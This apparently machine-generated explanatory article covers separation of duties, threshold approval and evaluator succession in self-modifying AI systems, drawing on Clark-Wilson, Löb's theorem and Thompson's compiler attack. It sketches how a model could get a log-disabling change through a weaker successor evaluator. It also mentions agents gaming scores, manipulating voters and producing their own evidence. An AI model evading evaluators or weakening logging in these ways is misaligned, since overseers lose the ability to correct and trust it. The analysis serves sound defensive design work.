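# Rules that only governance can enforce: separation of duties, threshold approval and the evaluator that must not approve its own replacement

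## What is a rule that only governance can enforce?

Separation of duty is the rule that no one party may carry out every step of a sensitive task. In a purchasing department, one employee submits the request, another places the order, a third takes delivery and a fourth authorises payment, so nobody can both invent a purchase and pay for it. A threshold rule, written k-of-n, requires at least k of n named approvers to agree before an action goes ahead. A company cheque that needs signatures from two of three directors follows a 2-of-3 rule. Both rules are much older than computers, and engineers now write them into AI systems that change themselves. They are awkward to apply when somebody proposes to change the part of the system that judges whether changes are acceptable.

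In computer security, a principal is whoever or whatever acts under one identity in a system, whether a person, a program or an AI agent. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as the unit of accountability. Its glossary also defines a principal that several people share, so one identity need not mean one person. A role is a job within the system, such as author or approver, and the permissions go with the job. One principal can often hold several roles without harm. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for organisations that run many AI agents, fits five human roles into the hours of two full-time employees in its central scenario, but it requires a policy's writer and its two signatories to be three different people.

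A property P of a system is an invariant if it is true of the starting state and every permitted change that starts with P true also leaves P true. P then survives any number of changes, by induction, so nobody has to examine the whole history. The argument gets harder when the rules that determine which changes are permitted are themselves part of the state. A permitted change to the rules may leave P true but allow a later change that breaks it. The property therefore has to cover the rules as well, including who may alter them and how, for the induction to work.

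### What upholds an invariant

An invariant must be enforced as well as stated. A mechanism may prevent a breach, a record may reveal it afterwards, or powers may be divided so that no single party can commit it.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) includes all three in its short list of "standing invariants". Its single gate is a mechanism: a control layer gives a verdict on each action a model intends before the action is carried out. Only a verdict of "allow" produces a token tied to that action, and no component that acts on the world accepts an action without its token. Its audit rule relies on a record. Every decision by a model or a human adds an entry to a chain, and each entry depends on a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering can be detected. Its policy rule allocates a power. The system may make its own policy stricter unaided, but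 a human must merge any change that makes it looser.

Where a mechanism is available, it gives the strongest support. *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (2026) leaves out any operation that would turn a program's text directly into a running program, so an agent that writes code cannot bypass the interpreter that governs execution, and nobody needs to watch for attempts. A record gives weaker support because it comes after the event, somebody has to read it, and it shows only what it captured. In the fintech startup that *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes, the records named the account that approved a change but not whoever had decided to accept it.

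Software can refuse to merge a looser policy that no human account has approved, but somebody still has to decide what counts as looser. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) orders grants of authority by permissiveness, placing one below another if it is no more permissive in any respect. Some pairs cannot be ordered because each grant is more permissive than the other in some respect. Similarly, a new evaluator will often catch some faults that the old one missed and miss some that the old one caught, so asking which is stricter does not settle whether the new one should take over.

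Most real invariants rely partly on code and partly on governance. In *CrossAudit* (2026), a model from one vendor audits scientific work by a model from another. A table lists the system's eight invariants and what enforces each. Code guarantees that no model can waive a failed scripted check. The rule that an auditor never judges output from its own model family is more weakly enforced, because the software reads the vendors' names from a configuration file, and those names are self-declared.

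A governance-only invariant is a rule that must always hold but whose decisive part no technical mechanism can check, so it depends on who holds which power. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term in computer security or law. Software can still enforce much of the rest of the rule. *ContextNest* (2026), which manages the documents that AI agents may rely on, has a governed mode in which the interface prevents authors from publishing their own documents. That check compares two identities, but it cannot establish whether they represent two independent judgements. Shajari states that a requirement nobody can reliably observe or enforce does not become a guarantee when it is written in machine-readable form.

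### An evaluator and its successor

Suppose a developer has a candidate model, M, that proposes changes to its own code, and an evaluator, E, that decides whether to accept them. E might be another model, a test suite with a pass mark, or a team. Somebody then proposes replacing E with a successor, E2. One of the developer's five named approvers for important decisions is E itself or, if only people may sign, the manager who is responsible for E. The goal is that no change to M takes effect unless an evaluator fit for the job has accepted it.

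Let the rule be that E's approval is enough to install E2. Then the following can happen.

1. M proposes a change that would switch off part of its activity log. E rejects it.
2. Somebody proposes E2. It is faster than E and agrees with E on every case anyone has tried, but it treats logging as optional.
3. E assesses E2. It looks for missing logs in models and has no test for an evaluator that ignores them, so it finds nothing wrong and approves.
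4. M submits the same change again, and E2 accepts it.

Every step followed the rules, since the gate allowed only changes that the evaluator in place at the time had accepted. An auditor who read the log would find each approval in order. But the developer has lost a fit evaluator, and the rule required consent only from the party least able to detect the loss.

An honest evaluator E with a blind spot tends to pass it on to its successor E2, since noticing the gap in E2 would take the ability that E lacks. Pressure from M makes this more likely. A system that searches for a high score will find whatever the scorer overlooks, as happened in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), where an agent scored highly on the checks without solving the underlying problem. A dishonest team that is responsible for both M and E and facing a deadline can also have E hand over to a more lenient successor, without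 E ever approving an objectionable change to M.

The damage can also accumulate. Suppose each evaluator chooses its own replacement, with an independent 5 percent chance of overlooking a serious flaw in it. After ten replacements, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one flawed evaluator has been chosen (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and that evaluator then chooses the next one.

The obvious repair is recusal, in which the other four approvers decide without E's vote, though E may still supply evidence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) similarly lets an AI search agent suggest revisions to the contract that defines acceptable work, but not approve them. Mechanisms can help with the handover. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) specifies a ledger that transfers authority from an agent's old generation to its new one in a single instant, so the two never hold it together.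 Such a ledger can control when E2 takes over, but the four approvers must still decide whether it should. Recusal changes very little if all four report to the manager responsible for E.

### Older versions of the rule

Lawyers call this principle *nemo judex in causa sua*, "nobody may be judge in their own cause". A Roman imperial decree stated it in 376, and Edward Coke gave the maxim its familiar wording in seventeenth-century England. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords applied it to the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, who had sat in a dispute between a canal company and a landowner while he owned shares in the company. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him, but the House held that his interest disqualified him. The same reasoning suits E, because a developer could seldom prove that an evaluator had favoured its own successor, and a rule that required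 proof would rarely apply.

The maxim fits only part of the case, though, because a test suite has no financial interest in the outcome. It should not decide on its own replacement because it may be wrong in a way it cannot detect. A closer precedent for this concern is the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. They argue that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different programs, organisations or people. As long as the keys stay apart, no single accident, deception or betrayal is enough to open the lock. Because the principle covers accidents as well as betrayal, it applies to an honest evaluator with a blind spot.

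### Clark and Wilson's two kinds of rule

In 1987 David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, set out which safeguards a computer can and cannot apply by itself. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they argued that security research had concentrated on the military's need to keep secrets and neglected the commercial need to keep records correct. Thirty-eight specialists met that October to test their proposed model, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) published a plain summary of it in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

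The model divides data into constrained items, which the system has to keep trustworthy, and unconstrained items, such as raw input. Users work on constrained items only through transformation procedures, which are programs that take the data from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a transfer posts both its debit and its credit, or it posts nothing. Integrity verification procedures check that the data agree with the real world. The model has nine rules. The system applies the four enforcement rules, while people have to judge whether the arrangements satisfy the five certification rules. The right-hand column below applies each rule to M, E and E2.

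| Rule | Kind | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Users reach constrained data only through transformation procedures | Enforcement | M's code changes only through the release program |
| Users need explicit authorisation for each operation | Enforcement | A list lets E accept changes to M and nothing else |
| The system authenticates every user | Enforcement | Each approval carries proof of the approver's identity |
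| Only a security officer may change authorisations | Enforcement | E cannot add a power to its own entry |
| Verification procedures confirm that constrained data match the real world | Certification | The version of M on record is the version in use |
| Transformation procedures keep valid data valid | Certification | The release program installs the approved change and no other |
| The arrangements separate duties | Certification | No one party can both propose E2 and install it |
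| The system logs every operation for audit | Certification | An auditor can reconstruct how E2 came into office |
| Procedures validate raw input or reject it | Certification | A malformed proposal never reaches M |

The workshop's summary describes the rule on duties as something "the system must enforce" but lists it under certification. The two are consistent because the system enforces authorisations that people must first check. An authorisation in this model is a triple of a user, a program and the data the user may run it on. Once somebody has written the triples down, a computer can apply them, but it cannot tell whether together they separate the duties that need separating. Suppose the developer's list gives the power to install E2 to the four other approvers and withholds it from E. The system will refuse E every time. But if two of the four work for the manager who answers for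 E, the list may well be inadequate. Nothing in the list shows this, so somebody who knows the organisation has to check it.

Clark and Wilson's scheme also restricts the people who do the checking. In their original wording, the second half of the enforcement rule on changing authorisations bars an agent who can certify a procedure from having the right to execute it. The workshop's summary gives a similar everyday rule, that the programmer of an application must not also be its user in live operation. A ban on E approving E2 is the same kind of rule, but somebody still has to choose the certifier.

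The model's designers wanted few certification rules and many enforcement rules, because certification is generally much harder to achieve. The workshop's participants thought "certification" was probably the wrong word. Saltzer and Schroeder had used "certify" for checking that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete, but judging whether duties are separate enough involves people as much as mechanisms. The underlying advice, to have the machine check everything it can and leave the rest to human judgement, has lasted better than the term. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for transactions by people, organisations and AI agents, still treats separation of duties and well-formed transactions as classical requirements.

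### Evaluators that change

Self-improving systems can now access their own evaluators. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a process in which a system changes its own code, models or training procedures so that later versions are better at changing themselves. Designers of such systems disagree about whether the system should be able to change its evaluator. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that edits its own code, prevents changes to the grader, and its kernel rejects any edit that alters a protected file by even one byte. The weak point was the operator's own verifiers, two of which were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, instead let the evaluator evolve. Their system generates challengers, and at set checkpoints a challenger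 replaces the incumbent if it scores better on a fixed set of cases with known answers. The incumbent has no say in the decision, which avoids the failure in the example, but whoever picks the fixed cases and controls the scoring harness now holds the power that E would have had. The same team concede in *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) that the fixed cases also limit the evaluation to what those cases can measure. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, draw the general rule that approval of a change to evaluators or update procedures must stay with an authority that the change cannot modify or replace. Their survey lists as an open problem which safety properties can serve as invariants across long runs of such changes.

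## How much of the rule against approving one's own replacement can a machine check?

In the example, a change that replaces E may take effect only if enough authorised approvers other than E accept it, each judging independently and on evidence that E did not control. Software can fully check some of these conditions, but it can do very little about others.

### Keys and people

Excluding E itself is easy if E signs its approvals with its own key, because a program can refuse any approval signed with that key. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a similar check in a system that seals the records of AI agents' runs so that an auditor can detect later tampering. For regulated releases, a proposer signs a proposal and an approver signs an approval that contains a digital fingerprint of it. The software accepts the pair only if the two keys differ, and an auditor can repeat the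 check without access to the developer's server. But the check compares the approver only with the proposer, so if an engineer proposes replacing E with E2 and E signs the approval, the keys differ and the change passes. To close that gap, the software would also have to compare the approver's key with the key of the evaluator being replaced.

Comparing keys cannot show how many people are involved. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili puts it, "one person can hold two keys", so NovaFabric claims only that two distinct keys authorised the change and leaves each deployment to tie keys to people. A program can, however, detect when one key is counted twice. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested approvals with three registered signers and 1,000 events per scenario, and a duplicate check stopped an attacker who tried to reach the threshold by reusing one signer's key. The experiment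 started with each key already assigned to a different signer, but in a real deployment whoever issues the keys has to ensure this.

### A valid signature is not permission

A genuine signature shows who approved a change but not whether they were entitled to. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) examines what a verifier needs before it admits a successor to an AI agent that persists while its memory, beliefs or software change. The paper compares two claims that propose the same successor, one with authority for the change and the other with a genuine credential from somebody who lacks that authority. A verifier that examines only the successor receives the same input both times, so it cannot accept one claim and reject the other. E2 might therefore match, byte for byte, a version that the approvers would have accepted and still take over without permission.

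He and Yu also generated 24 families of artificial test cases. A baseline that measured the similarity of the old and new states accepted 60 percent of the invalid cases, while their verifier classified all 576 held-out cases correctly. They present this result as showing conformity to a declared policy, not as evidence about a working organisation.

A program can check permission by looking up each signer in a list of who may approve what. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) treats whether an action was approved and whether the signer was allowed to approve it as separate checks, and reports that a system with only one of them was exploitable in practice. People must still judge whether the list gives this power to suitable people, which Clark and Wilson call certification.

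### Independence, evidence and appointment

Software can compare what the developer has recorded about the approvers, such as their employers, reporting lines or model vendors, and reject a panel whose members have too much in common. It cannot detect whether two managers agreed on the answer in private or relied on the same consultant, though the value of a second approver depends on this. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) tested a gate that requires several evaluators to agree before an AI agent may make a high-risk change. A single evaluator would have let through 61 of 200 malformed cases. The paper lists the evaluators' quality and independence among the conditions for its results.

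E can also influence a decision in which it has no vote. The four other approvers will want test results, and E may be the only system that can produce them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which an AI agent earns wider powers, up to a fixed ceiling, by building up a good record. If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the only guarantee is that its powers will not exceed the ceiling. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent cannot bring about with its current powers, such as a test by a separately controlled evaluator or a fresh human signature.

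In *AgentEvolver* (2026), agents build and test improvements to their own components, and software checks that each test case cites calls that really took place. Because the agent supplies the criterion for comparing the new component with the old, the check can establish that a test happened but not whether it was the right test.

The choice of approvers raises the same difficulty, because a log can show who appointed each of them but not who influenced the appointment or the appointee. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, design a scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent contribute to markets for and against letting it run. The agent has no money and no vote, so it is fully excluded in formal terms. But the voters' opinions depend partly on the agent's past behaviour, which it can adapt to win them over. Chandra and colleagues call the agent's manipulation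 of voters their central open problem. They also assume, without checking, that each voter is a different person.

### When an edit becomes a replacement

None of these checks starts until somebody has classified a change as a replacement. Suppose an engineer, without proposing E2, rewords the prompt that specifies what E looks for, removes four of E's two hundred tests and lowers its pass mark from 95 to 90. E keeps its name and key but now accepts changes it would have rejected a week earlier.

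Fingerprints can help a machine check this rule. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, ties a person's approval to a fingerprint of the exact bytes they read, so any later edit withdraws the approval. A developer could list every file that determines E's behaviour and treat any edit to one of them as a replacement. Somebody still has to draw up the list, and they may leave out a setting in a shared configuration file or a model that an outside vendor updates without notice. The policy would also send every spelling correction to four busy people for approval. They would soon want an exemption for minor edits, but a fingerprint cannot show which edits are minor.

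| Part of the rule | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| E does not approve | The approval does not carry E's key | Whether another key belongs to someone who answers for E |
| Several people approve | No key counts twice | Whether one person holds two keys |
| The approvers have authority | Each signer is on the list for this kind of change | Whether the list names suitable people |
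| They judge independently | Their recorded employers, managers or vendors differ | Whether they conferred, or relied on the same advice |
| They approved this version of E2 | The installed file matches the approved fingerprint | Whether they understood what they read |
| E did not control the evidence | The log shows which account ran each test | Whether E influenced the choice of tests or the results |
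| E did not choose the approvers | The log shows who made each appointment | Whether E, or its manager, influenced the choice |
| The change counts as a replacement | A listed file has changed | Whether the list is complete, and which edits matter |

### Who may come to hold a power

Most entries in the last column concern facts about people that the computer never receives. Mathematics also limits what a checker can establish, even when it has every relevant fact.

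Some permissions let their holder change the list of permissions, so E may have no power to install E2 today but hold a permission that would let it gain that power. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm can always detect this. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects change the table through commands. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed series of steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could give a right to a subject that should not have it.

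Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this safety question for every system of the kind. The table can simulate a general-purpose computer's memory, with rights standing for symbols, so that the right escapes exactly when the simulated program stops. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any given program will stop, which Alan Turing had proved no algorithm can do.

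Harrison and colleagues stressed that although the theorem rules out one algorithm for all systems, a particular system may still have an answer. They gave an algorithm for systems in which every command has a single step, but admitted that such systems were not very realistic. Lipton and Snyder soon found a restricted scheme in which the question can be answered in time proportional to the size of the problem, according to *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013). Small differences in the question matter a good deal, and *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) notes that natural versions of it range from NP-complete (solvable, but probably slow in the worst case) to undecidable. It adds that Tripunitara and Li later corrected several errors in widely circulated proofs.

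*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) finds a similar boundary in rules for AI agents that use tools. If the language used to write the rules is expressive enough, no algorithm can always tell whether a rule ever forbids anything. The question is decidable in a smaller language that can still express "authenticate before access" and "send nothing after permission is revoked".

For the developer in the example, a machine can determine whether E could ever acquire the right to install E2, because undecidability requires an unlimited supply of new subjects or objects. With six principals, two protected objects and two rights, the table has 24 yes-or-no entries and about 17 million possible states, which an ordinary computer can search. If a system may create new agents without limit, its set of commands must be restricted before anyone can rely on such an answer. In both cases the analysis covers only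 who can hold the power, not whether the holders are independent of E.

### Vouching for an equal

Suppose a program E accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe, and its proposed replacement E2 works the same way, with the same axioms and rules of inference. Call this shared system T. To approve E2 once and for all, E would have to prove that every change T proves safe is in fact safe. If □φ means "T proves φ", then E would have to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "change c is safe".

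Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. So if E could prove that E2 is reliable about a change c, it could also prove c safe, even when c is the change that switches off part of the log. A consistent T that can express the danger of that change therefore cannot prove that E2 is reliable about every change. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the same conclusion, that a proof system can prove itself reliable about a statement only if it can already prove the statement. Gödel's earlier theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, is the case in which φ is a contradiction.

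In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to a chain of agents, each of which has to prove that creating the next one serves a goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their argument, now known as the Löbian obstacle. A strong system can prove a weaker one sound, so the chain can continue if each agent reasons in a weaker system than its predecessor, but eventually the systems become too weak to be useful.

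*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) attributes the difficulty to requiring a machine to affirm every judgement its successor might ever make, which is much harder than accepting a single judgement. One remedy in the paper is to limit which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the difficulty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes only approximate trust over a limited period.

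Despite the obstacle, E can still prove particular facts about E2, for instance that no path through E2's code accepts a change that removes a logging call. The obstacle also doesn't support recusal, because an outside approver who reasons in T cannot prove T sound either. It applies only to evaluators that work by proof, which excludes the usual test suites, language models and human teams.

### Gates that estimate

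Evaluators more often score a change and accept it if the score is high enough, so they sometimes accept a bad change or reject a good one. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether such an evaluator can supervise an endless series of changes. Let δₙ be the chance that the evaluator accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts a safe one.

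Scrivens sets two conditions. The sum of all the δₙ must be finite, which leaves some chance that no unsafe change ever gets through. The sum of all the TPRₙ must be infinite, because otherwise the system would eventually stop improving. A gate with a constant 5 percent chance of error fails the first condition, since repeatedly adding 0.05 without end gives an infinite sum.

To keep the total risk finite, the gate has to become steadily stricter, for example with δₙ falling as 1/n². But safe and unsafe changes can look alike, so a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe ones. Scrivens shows that TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 3/4 and δₙ is 1/n², TPRₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, so the condition on improvement fails. Similar reasoning applies to any gate whose error rate falls as 1/n^p with p > 1, provided that safe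 and unsafe changes overlap in the way the theorem assumes. It also applies to a panel whose members must all agree, because the panel as a whole is still a gate that accepts or rejects.

A machine can rule out unsafe replacements by proof. If a version is known to be safe by a margin m, and a number L limits how far behaviour can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters, then every version within a distance of m/L is also safe. A gate that accepts only those versions never accepts an unsafe one. Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in which 147,456 parameters could be adjusted. All 50 sampled changes inside the accepted region were safe, and the gate's true positive rate was about 35 percent. L was estimated by sampling, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. "Safe" meant only that perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, stayed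 below twice its value before the change.

Scrivens also lists cases the result does not cover, including short runs, changes drawn from a finite set, and unsafe changes that a test can separate perfectly from safe ones. A gate that tightens very slowly might meet both conditions over an infinite run, but a strict limit still applies to any finite run. This matters more for M, which may change thousands of times, than for E, which rarely changes.

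For a single replacement of E, the quality of the tests matters most. If the scores of good and bad successors follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, the best possible gate that accepts 1 percent of bad successors accepts only about 9 percent of good ones, according to Scrivens's formula. If the centres are three standard deviations apart, it accepts about 75 percent. The escape by proof is less useful here because it covers small adjustments to an already verified model, and E2 may be a different model.

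### The tools that build the successor

A proof about E2's source code may not hold for the program that actually runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) demonstrated this with a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can execute. The C compiler was written in C, so each version compiled the next.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, first altered the compiler's source so that the compiler would recognise the Unix login program and make it accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into the compiled program. He compiled this version, installed it and removed both alterations from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source produced another compromised compiler.

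The same could happen if E's tools build E2. Even if four honest approvers read every line of E2's source and signed its fingerprint, the tools could still produce a program that treats logging as optional. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, David Wheeler described a partial remedy called diverse double-compiling. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave like the suspect one, but its bytes will differ because the second compiler generates different code. The checker then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler was faithfully built from its source, this final output matches it bit for bit.

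The test works only if compilation gives the same output every time and the second compiler does not contain a corresponding trick. People have to judge whether the two compilers are separate enough, as they do with two approvers. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so the test does not detect flaws in the source itself. The method is of little use if E2 is a trained neural network, because no readable source determines its behaviour and two training runs seldom give identical parameters.

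### A gate outside the improver's reach

Software can still enforce a large part of the rule. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* describes a system that proposes changes to its own policy in a restricted notation. The notation can express a new threshold or a blocked category, but it has no terms for the tests, the verifier or any other part that judges proposals, so the system cannot write a proposal to weaken them.

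A separate gate handles changes to the system's abilities and has five invariants of its own:

- It adopts a change only for a strict, verified gain.
- The improver cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- A single step can reverse any adoption.
- Stale tests alone cannot justify an adoption.
- The decision depends on outside checks of correctness, never on the model's confidence in itself.

The simplified model of the gate has only 72 reachable inputs, so a program can check them all, and the five invariants held for every one. The checker also caught all five of the paper's deliberately broken versions, one for each invariant. In a trial on real hardware, a small model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20 to 70 percent. The gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate.

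These results support the view that a designer can prevent an improver from changing the acceptance criteria. They come from one author, Deepak Soni, who graded the system with his own tests and calls this a fundamental limitation. The 72 inputs cover the acceptance logic but not the learned components, and checking a model of the gate does not verify all the code that runs.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) examined five systems that use language models to evolve programs. None of them prevented the part that proposes changes from reading the evaluator's source code, and three included that code in their prompts. The paper on one of them, CORAL, describes a private directory that agents cannot inspect or modify, but the protection in the released code is narrower.

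*L3M* relies more on formal proof, including a theorem that no agent can grant itself authority, and labels each main guarantee with its basis. One of these guarantees depends on the build process, rather than a proof, to prevent agents from forging the tokens that carry authority.

Someone would still be able to edit even a perfect version of Soni's gate. The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over the releases he describes, so somebody other than the improver kept changing what the system had to pass. The five invariants restrict only the improver, so a person who deletes a test or relaxes a criterion breaks none of them. The rule against approving one's own replacement must therefore also cover anyone who may edit the gate, and enforcing it on them again depends on how the developer has divided powers among people.

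## How does separating duties between people or programs work?

A developer that wants several people to take part in replacing E can limit the roles one person may hold, which computer scientists call static separation. It can also limit which of those roles the person may use at the same time (dynamic separation) and which steps the person may take on a particular item, depending on who has already acted on it (history-based separation). Usage of "dynamic" varies, however. Li, Bizri and Tripunitara (2004), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, use it for the history-based kind, while the American standard for role-based access control uses it for limits on using roles at the same time.

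### Holding a role, using it and having used it

Sybase's database software offers both static and dynamic separation. With the static option, an administrator can stop anyone from holding both the role that requests payments and the role that approves them. With the dynamic option, one person can be both a senior auditor and an equipment buyer but can't have both roles active at once.

Dynamic separation, which limits what a user can do within a session, does little to ensure that a second person takes part in a task. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob may order goods and authorise payments, but not in the same session. He can place an order as a buyer, log out, then log in again and authorise the payment. Each session belongs to one user, so any task that needs two people spans at least two sessions, and a limit within each session cannot stop one person from doing both steps. The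 limit can still reduce the damage from a mistake or a stolen login.

Static separation would stop Bob from holding both permissions at once, but not from holding one after the other. Suppose Bob places an order, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order. The same could happen at the developer if an engineer proposes E2 in March, joins the approvers in April and approves E2 in May. One remedy is to cancel a person's unfinished tasks before changing their permissions, and another is to keep a history.

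Under history-based separation, the system checks who took the earlier steps on an item before it allows the next one. The engineer could then approve somebody else's proposal but not E2. This suits a small team because its members can keep several roles, but the rule depends on an accurate record of who took each step.

### How many people does the task need?

Static separation has an exact definition. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the permissions that a task requires, and let k be a number greater than 1 and no greater than n. The policy holds if no k−1 users together have all n permissions. If perms(u) is the set of permissions that user u has, then for every choice of k−1 users

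perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}.

Here k is the number of people the task needs. In a threshold rule, by contrast, n counts approvers, not permissions.

Suppose replacing E takes four permissions: to propose E2, to test it, to approve it and to install it. Ana alone may propose and test E2, Ben alone may approve it, and Chen alone may install it. No two of them have all four permissions, so the task needs three people and the policy holds with k = 3 and n = 4.

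When k is 2, a computer can check the policy by looking for any single user who has every permission. For larger k, it has to check groups of users, and a company with 200 users has 19,900 pairs but about 2.5 billion groups of five. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a violation if they know which users are involved, but no known method quickly finds such a group, or rules one out, in every case.

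The proof starts from the set-covering problem, which is to decide whether some B sets from a given collection together contain every item on a list. Each item becomes a permission, each set becomes a user with those permissions, and k is set to B + 1. Then B sets cover the items exactly when k−1 users can complete the task. A fast way to check separation would therefore also solve set covering quickly, and nobody has found a fast general method for that. Checking only the latest change is still hard, because giving one user one more role leaves a smaller set-covering problem to solve.

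The check is difficult only when n and k can both grow. With four permissions, a user can have only 16 possible combinations, so a program can check E's case directly however many people the developer employs. An organisation with hundreds of sensitive tasks and thousands of staff is more likely to need a shortcut.

### Mutually exclusive roles

The usual shortcut is to declare some roles mutually exclusive. The general rule is that no user may hold t or more roles from a given set of m. This is quick to check, because whenever somebody assigns a user a role, the system only has to count that user's roles. For E, the developer could create three roles (an author with permission to propose and test, an approver and an installer) and bar everyone from holding more than one.

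In the longer journal version of *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri warn against confusing exclusion rules with the policy they are meant to enforce. Suppose somebody gives the approver role permission to install. No user breaks the exclusion rule, but Ana and Ben can now replace E without Chen. Whether a set of exclusion rules enforces a policy depends on what each role permits, and checking this is coNP-complete as well. The check is more manageable in practice, because a program can translate it into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. The developer also needs to repeat it only when the exclusion rules or a role's permissions change, not every time somebody joins a team.

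Exclusion rules can also be stricter than necessary. With k = 3, the policy lets one person both propose and test, or both approve and install, if everyone else has a single permission. A rule applied to each user separately cannot allow both arrangements, because Ana could then propose and test while Chen approves and installs, and together they could replace E. The rule therefore has to forbid a harmless arrangement. Li and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for generating rules that are no stricter than necessary.

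### The right to hand out rights

Permissions rarely stay as they were first assigned. For example, Ben might delegate his permission to Chen when he goes on leave. Separately, the developer might let Ana assign roles because she manages the team's accounts.

| Change | Effect | Smallest group that can replace E |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ana proposes and tests, Ben approves, Chen installs | Ana, Ben and Chen |
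| Ben delegates approval to Chen | Chen can approve and install | Ana and Chen |
| Ana may assign roles | Ana can give herself the permissions to approve and install | Ana |

Any list of permissions shows the delegation, but it might not show Ana's new power. Until she uses that power, the four permissions stay with their original holders, and a program that applies the definition to them still reports that the task needs three people. By the time the report changes, Ana may already have installed E2.

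Administrative rights must therefore count towards the total. A safer test assumes that each person holds every permission they could obtain alone, then looks for the smallest group. It must also include permissions that a group could obtain together, because one member may be able to request a role that another can grant. For a fixed set of people and permissions, a program can search all the reachable states, just as it could to check whether E might ever gain the right to install E2.

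The search will miss any power that nobody has listed as a permission. If Ana cannot assign roles to herself but can create accounts, she can create one, give it the approver role and log in with it. Anyone who can reset Ben's password can act as Ben. If Chen's permission to install in practice gives him full control of the server, he may be able to switch off the program that checks for Ben's approval, and the smallest group is then Chen alone.

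An AI agent may pass part of its authority to another agent, which adds more delegations to track. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping a graph of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, separate from the record of where information came from. This graph would show Ben's delegation to Chen. It would show Ana's position only if it also included authority she could grant but had not yet granted.

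### The institutional standard

The standard institutional form of the rule is control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", in the US standards institute NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53. The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access authorisations that support the separation. The Art of Service's *AC-5 Separation of Duties* reproduces both requirements. STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties* lists the control for moderate- and high-impact systems.

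Each organisation chooses which duties to separate under AC-5, so a developer could comply while letting one person or program both propose and approve a new evaluator. According to the official discussion in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, however, organisations should ensure that the people who administer access control do not also administer audit. If Ana assigns roles, somebody else should control the log of role changes. She could still make herself an approver, but the change would be harder to hide.

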